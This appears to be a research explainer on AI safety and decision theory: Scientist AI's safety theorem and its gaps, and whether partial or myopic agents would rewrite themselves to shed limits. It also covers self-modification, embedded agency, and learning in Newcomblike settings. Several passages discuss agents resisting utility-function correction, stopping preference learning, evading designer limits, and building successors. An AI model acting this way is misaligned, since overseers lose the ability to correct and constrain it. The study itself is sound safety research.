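The theorem holds because the dangerous share of each band starts at R_shell or less and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the average over all bands can't exceed R_shell times C_bad. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were instead a trillion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the product is small, and neither number can be computed directly in practice.

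Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot severely harms 100 users, which takes 100 harmful replies to each user. The Guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

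They say this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors may be far from independent, because a general tendency to underestimate the danger of friendly-sounding replies could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a million in some loss band had that tendency, R_shell would be at least 10^−6. In an appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if a network can make the relevant errors with little effect on its loss.

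The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training cannot distinguish dangerous Predictors by their effects, so it can favour them only if they happen to share some other feature that it favours. Researchers could look for such features by comparing Predictors with similar losses. They could also search for dangerous Predictors within a loss band. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, though it could still be large if they found none.

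The argument also requires the ideal posterior to be safe when the Guardrail checks its answers. The Guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a one-in-a-million harm by 0.1, a Guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would allow each one, but together they could raise the harm's probability to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leave the details to future work.

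### Hidden goals and hidden beliefs

Training might accidentally produce an inner optimizer with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies regardless of how a Predictor's errors arise. An inner optimizer could cause serious harm only by making the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous Predictor, so the theorem already covers this case.

But counting inner optimizers does not show that they are rare. As Hubinger argued about full optimizers, a goal may have a short description, and a single goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors. Random starting weights would rarely contain such a goal. The greater concern is C_bad, because training would favour the ability to plan if it helped a network predict planners. If goals often developed along with that ability, training could make dangerous Predictors much more common.

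A similar concern about Armstrong and O'Rourke's design came up in the discussion of the *Counterfactual Oracles* post. A safe oracle would have to minimize its error while acting as if it had no influence on the correct answer, even if it found a way to influence that answer. The post's author thought this was "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

A Predictor might also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Alignment researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI has a component, the Explainer, that generates written reasons for an answer. The Predictor estimates how likely each reason is to be true, and the final answer can use those estimates. People can read the reasons, and those that don't support the conclusion should increase the training loss.

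Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. They say their theorem doesn't need a complete solution, since a hidden belief could lead to serious harm only through coordinated errors. But this reply again depends on C_bad and R_shell being small.

### Selection between training runs

The fixed dataset prevents feedback within a single training run. After deployment, developers may add records of what happened to the dataset for the next run. The new Predictor can then learn how people responded to earlier forecasts without being rewarded for those responses.

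The theorem covers one Predictor from one training run, not a market in which several compete. If developers keep whichever Predictor was most accurate after deployment, they favour any that made the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between saved versions in this way, but they can't impose that rule on customers. Customers who stop paying for inaccurate forecasts create much the same selection pressure as the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

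### Agency in the surrounding code

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how Scientist AI could form part of an agent. The Scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with fixed safety thresholds before installing anything.

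The whole system can therefore pursue goals even if the Predictor has none. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not cover the safety of such agents or deliberate misuse. Lu and Bengio recommend surrounding the Predictor with independent checks, restricted permissions and monitoring.

The Scaffold could also use the Predictor to screen proposals from a separate, untrusted AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system, and asks why anyone would use the untrusted system if the Predictor were equally capable. One possible answer is that making a good plan takes different skills from judging one. But Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown how capable the Predictor would be at either task.

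## Whether a partial agent would remove its own limits

Designers may succeed in building a partial agent, but an agent able to study its own reasoning might not stay partial. Demski long assumed that it would not, or as *Partial Agency* puts it, that "all agents want to be full agents". The argument has four steps:

1. A partial agent forgoes gains that it could get through a channel it treats as fixed.
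2. An agent that can reflect on its own reasoning will notice those gains.
3. If it expects to do better under another decision rule, it can adopt that rule, or bind its later choices to follow it.
4. It will therefore become a full agent.

A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it and could rewrite it would choose to keep it. The argument implies that only full agency is reflectively stable. But the third step relies on an unstated assumption about what the agent holds fixed when it compares its present rule with the alternative. Whether the agent expects to gain by switching depends on that choice.

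### Two ways to judge the same change

In the earlier candle example, a newspaper announces a probability p that the shops will run out, and the true probability is then 0.1 + 0.5p. The newspaper has settled on 0.2 by refitting its forecasts. It now considers a new rule of announcing whatever number gives the lowest loss after readers have reacted, which is 0.

| How the newspaper judges the switch | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0 | Decision |
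|---|---|---|---|
| With the chance of a shortage held at 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Keep the old rule |
| With its own influence counted | 0.16 | 0.10 | Switch |

A newspaper that treats the chance as fixed may know that announcing 0 would lower it, but it gives that effect no weight when choosing a forecast or a rule for forecasting.

Reflection also gives a newspaper with either standard no reason to adopt the other. If it somehow ended up announcing 0, a newspaper that judges with the chance held fixed would drift back towards 0.2, while one that counts its influence would stay at 0.

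Armstrong's robot is stable in the same way. It treats the chance that someone will press its off button as fixed. Under that assumption, rewriting itself to cover the button would bring a small loss, so it leaves its code unchanged.

The danger is a system that judges its answers by one standard and its design by another. For example, a forecaster might treat outcomes as fixed while a separate planning program chooses between forecasting methods by their recorded losses. The planner would then tend to replace the forecaster.

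### Paying to bind one's later choices

Some agents judge their options by a standard that changes over time. Suppose an agent gives today's rewards full weight and halves all later ones. It prefers 10 points now to 15 points tomorrow, which it values at 7.5. But the day before, it values the same two rewards at 5 and 7.5, so it plans to wait. If it foresees that it will change its mind, it will give up as many as 2.5 points that day to bind itself to the plan.

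Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed this conflict and described three ways people handle it. People who don't notice it keep abandoning their plans. Strotz called them spendthrifts, and economists now call them naive. A naive agent won't sacrifice anything to bind itself, because it expects to wait anyway, but then it takes the 10 points. The second step of the argument therefore fails for such an agent.

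Agents that notice the conflict are called sophisticated, and they can precommit to a plan. Strotz thought precommitment explained why people joined Christmas clubs, which were savings plans with low rates of return. Strotz also chose to receive an academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, and gave up the interest. A sophisticated agent that can't bind itself looks for the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

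Binding works only if it is hard to undo. When the day comes, the agent values the 10 points at 10 and the 15 points at 7.5, so it would trade as much as 2.5 points for its release. A trader who bound it for 2 points and then unexpectedly offered to release it for 2 more would leave it with 6 points in all. Strotz's epigraph is the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

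Binding benefits today's agent but leaves tomorrow's agent worse off by its own standard, so it is unclear whether binding is a gain overall. Strotz compared a person over time to an infinity of individuals, and doubted that there was a single set of wishes for an outsider to respect. He still leaned towards the self that plans ahead, because he trusted people to allocate their resources sensibly between dates that were all far off.

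Strotz also asked why people don't bind themselves more often, and answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Suppose there is a 25% chance of an emergency in which the 10 points would be worth 30 on the day. A day ahead, the unbound agent expects 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.5, the same as it would get by binding itself to wait, so it would give up nothing for the lock.

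If the agent could rewrite its entire discounting rule, it would lock in the weights it gives each day now, which are 1 for today and ½ for every later day. From tomorrow on, it would weigh all days equally and be perfectly patient. But it would still take 10 points today over 15 tomorrow.

Other impatient agents would stay impatient. The hyperbolic discounter described earlier would freeze its weights at 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Its plans would then never conflict, but it would still prefer 10 points on day 2 to 14 on day 3. An agent that discounts at a constant rate has no such conflict to remove. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges changes by its present values will not alter its utility function or its discount rate. Reflection makes these impatient agents consistent over time, but it does not make them fully optimize the undiscounted total.

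The pressure can also be weak. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's weights shift only slightly from one step to the next, leaving later decisions to its later selves loses it little, as measured by its original weights. Rounding errors in a discount rate, for example, give the agent almost no reason to sacrifice anything to lock in its original weights.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

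A causal decision theorist has a similar problem, because it treats predictions as fixed once they are in the past. Suppose that a causal agent learns on Tuesday that it will face Newcomb's problem twice on Friday. One predictor studied it on Monday and has already sealed the box. The other will study it on Wednesday. Both are right 99% of the time. On Tuesday, the agent calculates as follows, where q is its probability that Monday's predictor put in the million:

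| | Monday's predictor | Wednesday's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box on Friday | q × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes on Friday | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Value of becoming a one-boxer | −$1,000 | $979,000 |

The agent would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer when it faces Wednesday's predictor, but it would refuse to make the same change for Monday's predictor, even for free. After rewriting itself, it expects $990,000 from Wednesday's problem and only $11,000 from Monday's, if Monday's predictor foresaw all this with the usual accuracy. A functional agent expects $990,000 from each.

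So causal decision theory isn't reflectively stable for an agent that expects to meet predictors, but such an agent would not rewrite itself into a functional or evidential one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent would reject an offer to bind itself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because its code can influence a later predictor but not a lesion. For the same reason, the rewritten agent would cooperate with copies of itself made after Tuesday and defect against a twin who already existed and reasoned separately.

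How much a causal agent would pay to bind itself also depends on how accurate the predictors are. In another problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, a causal agent pays. Beforehand, if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to become a refuser, because she never blackmails refusers. If she mistakenly targets 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, and the binding is worth only $100. At an error rate above 0.1%, a causal agent would rather remain a payer.

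Predictors can make even a constant-rate discounter's preferences change over time, as in Demski's example of Newcomb problems spaced decades apart. Suppose an agent values money 20% less for each year of delay and meets a predictor every 40 years. Even if taking both boxes today cost it the whole $979,000 advantage of taking one box next time, that loss would be worth only about $130 today. It therefore takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. But it would also pay up to about $130 now to make sure that it takes one box next time, even though it will prefer to take both when the time comes.

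In Newcomb's problem, an agent can learn from experience to take both boxes. If it sometimes chooses at random, and the predictor can't foresee those choices, it will find that the contents of the opaque box don't depend on its choice and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory is, as far as they know, reflectively stable in "fair" problems, where payoffs depend only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They have no proof and no formal definition of fairness. They also accept that a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. An agent that follows a different theory would gain by switching if it learned of the offer early enough.

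### Agents with no stake in later steps

An absolutely myopic agent values only the reward of the present step. It gains nothing in that step from a lock on its later choices or from rewriting the rule it will follow later, so it would give up no reward for either. The third step of the argument therefore fails for this agent, even if it understands exactly how much its later selves will lose.

A myopic agent also has no reason to defend its myopia. If a programmer wants to make it far-sighted from tomorrow, it loses nothing today by agreeing. It would help with the change for the smallest immediate reward, and would build a far-sighted successor for the same reward. Designers who want a system that accepts correction may welcome this indifference, but they can't rely on the system to stay myopic. The agent also stops being indifferent if a change can pay off within a single step. If that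 step is a month of work, the agent might well rewrite itself on the first day to do better by the end of the month.

### Judging changes by present goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyze self-modification formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They assume that an agent can replace its own policy or utility function at any time, and compare three ways of valuing the future. In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

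For example, suppose the program discounts utility by a factor of 0.9 per step and averages 0.6 per step while it is trying to win. After the change, it would move carelessly and average only 0.1 by the original measure. A constant utility of u per step has a discounted total of 10u.

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Value of no change | Value of the change |
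|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The policy it will really have | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic program types the command, but the realistic program does not, because it predicts that its successor would lose at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will be just as good by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard's earlier proof required each change to bring a strict gain. Theirs does not, so their agent may also make changes that leave its prospects the same, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

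Of the three programs, the ignorant one is the partial agent. Its present action can change how it will act later, but it treats its later policy as fixed. It therefore expects the same result whether or not it types the command, so it might type it by accident or damage its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on the assumption that actions never affect the agent itself are typically of this kind. Such agents have no reason to remove their limit, but the limit doesn't protect them from accidentally adopting a worse policy.

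Realistic agents defend their goals, but not every limit a designer might add. Everitt and colleagues list three problems. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist having it corrected. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will want to stop the learning. And if designers make the agent explore by trying random actions, this usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. In each case, the limit is not part of the utility function the agent uses to judge changes. A newspaper or robot that holds something fixed in every judgement, including judgements about its own code, has no standpoint outside that limit from which to judge removing it.

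The theorem doesn't cover the two clearest examples of agents that undo their own limits. It assumes that agents discount at a constant rate, which excludes the present-biased agent. It also assumes that an agent's observations depend only on its ordinary actions, not on its modifications, which excludes predictors and blackmailers who read its code. Finally, it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, an assumption Everitt and colleagues would like to relax.

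### Self-improvement as a drive

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has made the best-known case that advanced systems will remove their own limits. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), an essay from his website, treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement. It argues that systems will use the resources they acquire to become more rational, so that rational systems form "a kind of attracting surface" towards which other designs move.

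Omohundro also doubts that designers could block this. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) describes a hypothetical system that feels nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its source code. The system would treat the nausea as a problem to solve. It might build other agents to run the improved computations, or add a layer of interpreted code on top of its own and change only that layer.

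Omohundro's argument is persuasive for a system that wants something the limit prevents it from getting. The nauseous system still judges by its goals that it would be better off improved, and the exploring agent of Everitt and colleagues judges that it would be better off without exploration. Prohibiting edits to one file would do little to stop either of them. But the argument applies only if the limit is irrational by the system's own standard. The present-biased agent meets this condition, since a trader can sell it a lock and then a key. The newspaper that announces 0.2 does not, because the alternative is worse by its own standard.

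Omohundro argued in 2008 for a second drive with the opposite effect, which Everitt and colleagues summarize as a drive to preserve goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions share it. Whether a capable agent removes a limit or protects it may therefore depend on whether the limit is part of its goals or an obstacle to them. Designers would have to know which kind of limit their training had produced, but both kinds could lead to identical behaviour during training.

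### Bargaining between successive selves

An agent that can't rewrite or bind itself might still come to terms with its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter treat each time step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights on the rewards. Suppose that at step 1 the weights on the first three rewards are 2, 1 and 2, and that at step 2 the weights on the second and third rewards will be 3 and 1. The first player can take 4 points immediately, which it values at 8. Otherwise it gets 1 point and lets the second player choose between two options:

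- 3 points at step 2 are worth 9 to the second player, and leave the first with a total of 5.
- 1 point at step 2 and 3 points at step 3 are worth 6 to the second player, and would give the first a total of 9.

The first player prefers the patient option but knows the second will not choose it, so it takes the 4 points. It would gain only 1 point from being able to bind the second player.

This kind of foresight can help a short-sighted agent without making it value more distant rewards. Lattimore and Hutter's agent that counts only the present reward and the next one never collected its growing prize, because it always expected to collect at the next step. If it takes into account how its later selves will choose, it can settle on a rule of collecting only at even-numbered steps. It then passes at step 1 and collects ⅔ at step 2, because it knows that it would pass at step 3 and, at step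 2, it gives no weight to the reward at step 4. But collecting only at odd-numbered steps is also an equilibrium, and yields ½. Lattimore and Hutter count this lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

Agents can do better still if they treat similar decisions as linked. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A causal agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make its later selves go. A functional agent reasons that it will decide next week the same way it decides this week, and therefore goes to the gym.

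The agent that halves later rewards could escape its impatience in this way. Suppose it must choose between 10 points now and 15 a day later on each of three days, and assumes that whatever it chooses today it will choose every time. Always taking the 10 is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, and always waiting is worth 3 × 7.5 = 22.5, so it waits. If it faced the choice only twice, both options would be worth 15.

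Absolutely myopic selves have less to offer each other. In the earlier button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, where pressing helps the present agent a little and hurts the next one a lot, every agent but the first would like an agreement not to press. But an agent that refrains helps its successor, and the successor cannot help it in return. The agents will keep the agreement only if they treat their own choice as determining, or revealing, what their predecessors chose.

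*Open Problems with Myopia* therefore proposes looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that meets five requirements. The agent should defect against copies of itself and cheat on deals that rest only on shared reasoning. It should never doubt which agent it is. It should refuse bets like the earlier one in which someone hands over £1 after the coin has landed heads. Finally, it should never turn itself into an agent without these limits, or build one. Causal decision theory meets at least three of the requirements but fails the last, because a causal agent gains by rewriting itself before a prediction. A causal agent that cared only about the present step would not have that motive, unless the prediction and the payoff both fell within that step.

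### Which limits last

Whether a limit survives reflection depends mostly on whether the agent's standard stays the same over time and also governs its judgements about itself.

| Agent | Fate of the limit |
|---|---|
| Forecaster that holds outcomes fixed, for rules as well as forecasts | Stable |
| Constant-rate discounter that meets no predictors | Stable |
| Agent that values only the present step | Indifferent |
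| Agent that ignores its power to change its own policy | Indifferent |
| Present-biased agent that foresees its changes of mind | Binds itself if it can |
| Causal agent that expects to meet predictors | Rewrites itself for later predictions only |
| Goal-seeker with an added rule that lowers its expected utility | Removes the rule if it can |

Stability here means only that the agent has no reason of its own to change. Further training, a programmer or a bug could still change it. Building a forecaster that applies one standard everywhere is also harder than describing one. A stop-gradient restricts updates during training, but it doesn't determine how the trained system will reason if someone later asks it to improve its own code.

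In the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, one reader expected ordinary reinforcement learning in suitable training environments to produce most of the proposed limits, but thought the ban on self-modification would be hard to guarantee. If an agent had long-term values that the ban frustrated, those values might prevail once it had reasoned for long enough. Another reader suggested that an agent with such limits might see agents that make deals across time as sacrificing utility for no reason.

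## Whether full agency is a coherent ideal

An agent that drops one of its limits moves towards full agency, but a full agent may not be possible. Rohin Shah gave the clearest picture of one in the comments on *Partial Agency*. He described a learning algorithm that runs outside the universe. It simulates all of history with the agent inside, computes the reward at the end, improves the agent's policy and runs history again, until no change to the policy increases the reward.

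The resulting agent uses every channel of influence. If a predictor studies it before filling a box, histories in which it takes both boxes end with less money, so the algorithm drops that policy. If its opponents in a game of chicken react to its reputation, the algorithm finds the most profitable reputation. Demski replied that this was roughly what he meant by full agency.

A learner inside the world can't copy this method. It goes through history only once and is too small to simulate the whole world in detail, so it has to learn from separate pieces of experience, which it usually treats as independent. Shah concluded that any learner inside the world falls short of one outside it in some way, and that these shortfalls produce partial agency.

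*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related difficulty. A person playing a video game acts on the game from outside, but an agent in the real world is part of the world it is trying to predict. Suppose the agent is offered a choice of $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $10. The probability of any result given that it takes the $5 is then 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that reasons by searching for proofs can do worse. It may prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, and so take the $5. The statement it proved is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

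### Obstacles inside the world

Shah's algorithm does not discount later rewards, and Demski points out that the limit of no discounting is not always well defined. The growing prize described earlier, worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second and ¾ at the third, is an example. An agent that can plan ahead and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step should collect it at step 3. With a factor of 0.999 it should wait until step 31, and with 0.99999 until step 316. With no discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best plan, and an agent that keeps waiting never collects the prize.

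Updatelessness causes trouble when the uncertainty is about logic. Suppose the earlier £1 bet depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, instead of on a coin toss. An updateless agent should choose as if it had not yet calculated the digit. But it needs some mathematics to reason at all, and nobody has settled which mathematical facts it should set aside. The post *Open problem* says that agents which update on logical facts are reflectively unstable, but it is unclear how they could avoid updating. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried a predictor that favours sequences with short descriptions. The digits of pi have a very short description, so if such a predictor is powerful, its probabilities already reflect the digits and it cannot treat them like coin tosses.

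Choosing a policy in advance is also harder than choosing an act. An agent with two possible actions and 30 possible observations must compare over a billion policies beforehand, but only two actions once it has made an observation. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent must make this larger choice when it knows least, and that it may later think of possibilities it had not considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that when agents think of new possibilities, they revise their starting beliefs and then reconsider their commitments.

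In the comments on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can react to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide how much its later actions should depend on what it learns. Letting its actions depend on an opponent's moves helps an agent avoid a crash in a game of chicken, but also lets the opponent exploit it. The best compromise depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so two updateless agents with different beliefs may make incompatible commitments.

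Another commenter suggested updating on calculations but not on observations, and accepting some losses in bets like the one about pi. Soto doubted that every other agent would give up the advantages of not updating on logic. Updatelessness therefore seems to come in many degrees, and nobody has shown that any one degree is right for every agent.

An environment can also defeat a particular learner. For any deterministic program that chooses left or right each day, a world with enough computing power can run a copy to predict each choice and pay £1 only for the opposite one. The program never earns anything, while a program that always did the reverse would earn £1 a day in the same world. Shah's algorithm could discover the better program by replaying history, and nothing in the world can run a copy of the algorithm itself. A learner inside the world could earn 50p a day on average by choosing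 with an unpredictable coin toss.

### The gradient gap

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) adds an obstacle that arises even without predictors. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain and then sees rain knows that a higher number would have scored better. But a café owner who charges £4 for a coffee and takes £300 that day can't tell from the takings whether £3.50 or £4.50 would have earned more, or whether some of the money was due to a decision made weeks ago, such as hiring a better cook.

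Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. Feedback on a prediction shows which way to change it, but feedback on an action doesn't show what reward other actions would have brought. An agent has to get that information from a predictive model. The café owner might learn to predict sales at different prices, then choose the price with the highest predicted takings. In "actor-critic" reinforcement learning, a component called the critic learns to predict total future reward, and another called the actor learns to favour actions that raise the critic's prediction.

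This suggests a mind with two levels. One forms beliefs and is trained only for accuracy, while the other uses those beliefs to choose actions. Demski argues that goals must not influence the first level. If the café owner's wish for high takings could change the sales forecast, the forecast could become more optimistic even if the owner hadn't chosen a better price, and it would no longer be a reliable guide.

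Demski compares this danger to an early problem in AI. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on programs made of many small rules. A rule that led to a reward passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules then accumulated a lot of reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything.

This is a further reason to think that a full agent needs a partial one inside it. Demski finds this awkward because an agent that pursues both accuracy and utility looks like two agents, and if it removed the barrier between them, it would destroy what allowed it to learn. Strict separation is also impractical, because an agent's goals should affect which subjects it studies and how much computing power it uses on them. This problem may be less serious, because the café owner can decide to study coffee prices without deciding what the answer will be.

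Shah saw accurate belief as a means to other goals, and expected the distinction between means and ends to explain more here than the one between partial and full agency. Demski answered that this does not explain why beliefs are fitted to facts and not the reverse. He also suggested that fuller agents often want more partial processes as components, but he was unsure whether this held for a fully agentic ideal, since a completely updateless agent would never update its beliefs.

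### Demski's conjecture

If Demski's conjecture about Pareto improvements is right, no learning system eventually learns to take them all, so none produces full agency. He based the conjecture on an analogy with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design incentives. The hypotheses inside a learner compete rather like people under a set of rules, and economists have often proved that no set of rules can achieve everything its designer wants. *The Credit Assignment Problem* adds a second argument, that the conjecture is true if learning to act always requires a model and models always bring some form of myopia. Demski did not give this argument a high probability.

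Demski also gave a reason to doubt the conjecture. Agents that foresee their own inconsistency often change themselves to become more consistent, as the present-biased agent does when it binds itself. If many kinds of agent move towards full agency in this way, it should not be very hard to design training that starts this change. The conjecture is also vague, because Demski did not define what it means to learn to take an improvement.

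Policy-gradient methods seem to close the gradient gap without a model. Suppose the café owner chooses at random between two prices, which bring in £300 and £310 a day. After each day, the method makes the price just charged more likely, in proportion to the takings. When both prices are equally likely, a day at the better price pushes the owner towards it by 155 units, and a day at the other price pushes the owner away from it by 150. The average push towards the better price is only 2.5 units a day, but over many days it leads the owner to favour that price.

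The method is simple but very noisy. Demski points out that it also seems to need a world that keeps returning to the same situations, so that the errors can cancel out. In a world as large as ours, that could take longer than any agent will exist. He discusses an alternative by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent tries a change to itself and undoes it if its average reward then falls below its lifetime average. This agent doesn't need the world to repeat itself, but if rewards steadily decline for reasons outside its control, it will undo every change, including the good ones.

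Policy gradients also leave out a channel when others respond to the policy itself. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking one box. With probability p, the opaque box holds 10. Taking both boxes always adds 5. The average reward is therefore

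p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

An agent that always takes one box gets 10 per round, and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But at any fixed probability p of taking one box, taking both yields 5 more. The usual policy-gradient estimate includes this difference as −5 but leaves out the +10 from the predictor's response to p, so it pushes p down to 0. The full derivative, +5, would push p up to 1. The council in the fuel-queue example left out the same kind of term.

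Bell and colleagues prove a related result for learners that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does. If such a learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes. In some other problems, these learners never settle.

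They give the more practical example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and careful driving may look better. But once drivers know that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, a disadvantage that the random trial doesn't reveal. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about a job applicant. Stealing once at random might go unpunished, but an interviewer who can read character won't hire a security guard who is disposed to steal.

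These results support the conjecture for some common learners, which miss a change of policy that would double their average reward in every round. The results don't rule out other methods. A learner could follow one policy for 1,000 rounds and another for the next 1,000, then compare the total rewards. If the predictor kept responding to the current policy, this learner would find that taking one box earns more reward. Demski describes an algorithm by Tobias Glasmachers and Schmidhuber that tests policies in increasingly long trials, but it too assumes that the world keeps returning to the same states.

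Evolution shows that a process can improve behaviour without a model, because each genome's reproductive success directly determines how common it becomes. But it isn't a clear counterexample to the conjecture, since a population can evolve to extinction, which suggests that evolution is itself myopic. An animal also can't learn this way during its life, because the process works by letting some animals die. Engineers who breed programs have to decide which ones to keep, so they need their own way of judging behaviour.

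### Later results on learners inside the world

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives learners a way to model one another without endless regress. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The oracle answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with this device can include each other among their hypotheses. If they choose actions by Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. So even these idealized learners end up in the state that Demski originally used as an example of partial agency.

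Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, get further by having agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which Nash players ignore, and so can cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. But if the agent believes that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible world, it never tries a change and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make the policy look best.

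Their ideal agents also can't run on any computer, and they predict each other consistently only because they all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how self-prediction can fail without such an oracle. They study a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers all computable environments and favours simple ones. The variant predicts its actions and observations together. In a world where each observation copies the last action, some sequences of actions prevent it from ever learning this rule. In their proof, however, an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself.

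Planning through a predictor is much easier when the agent is given the model. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case results. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the other holds $1. The agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. But it is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. The conjecture is about whether a learner could discover that policy without being told either.

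It is also uncertain whether a fuller agent would remain one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how their agents could safely rewrite their own decision rules or goals.
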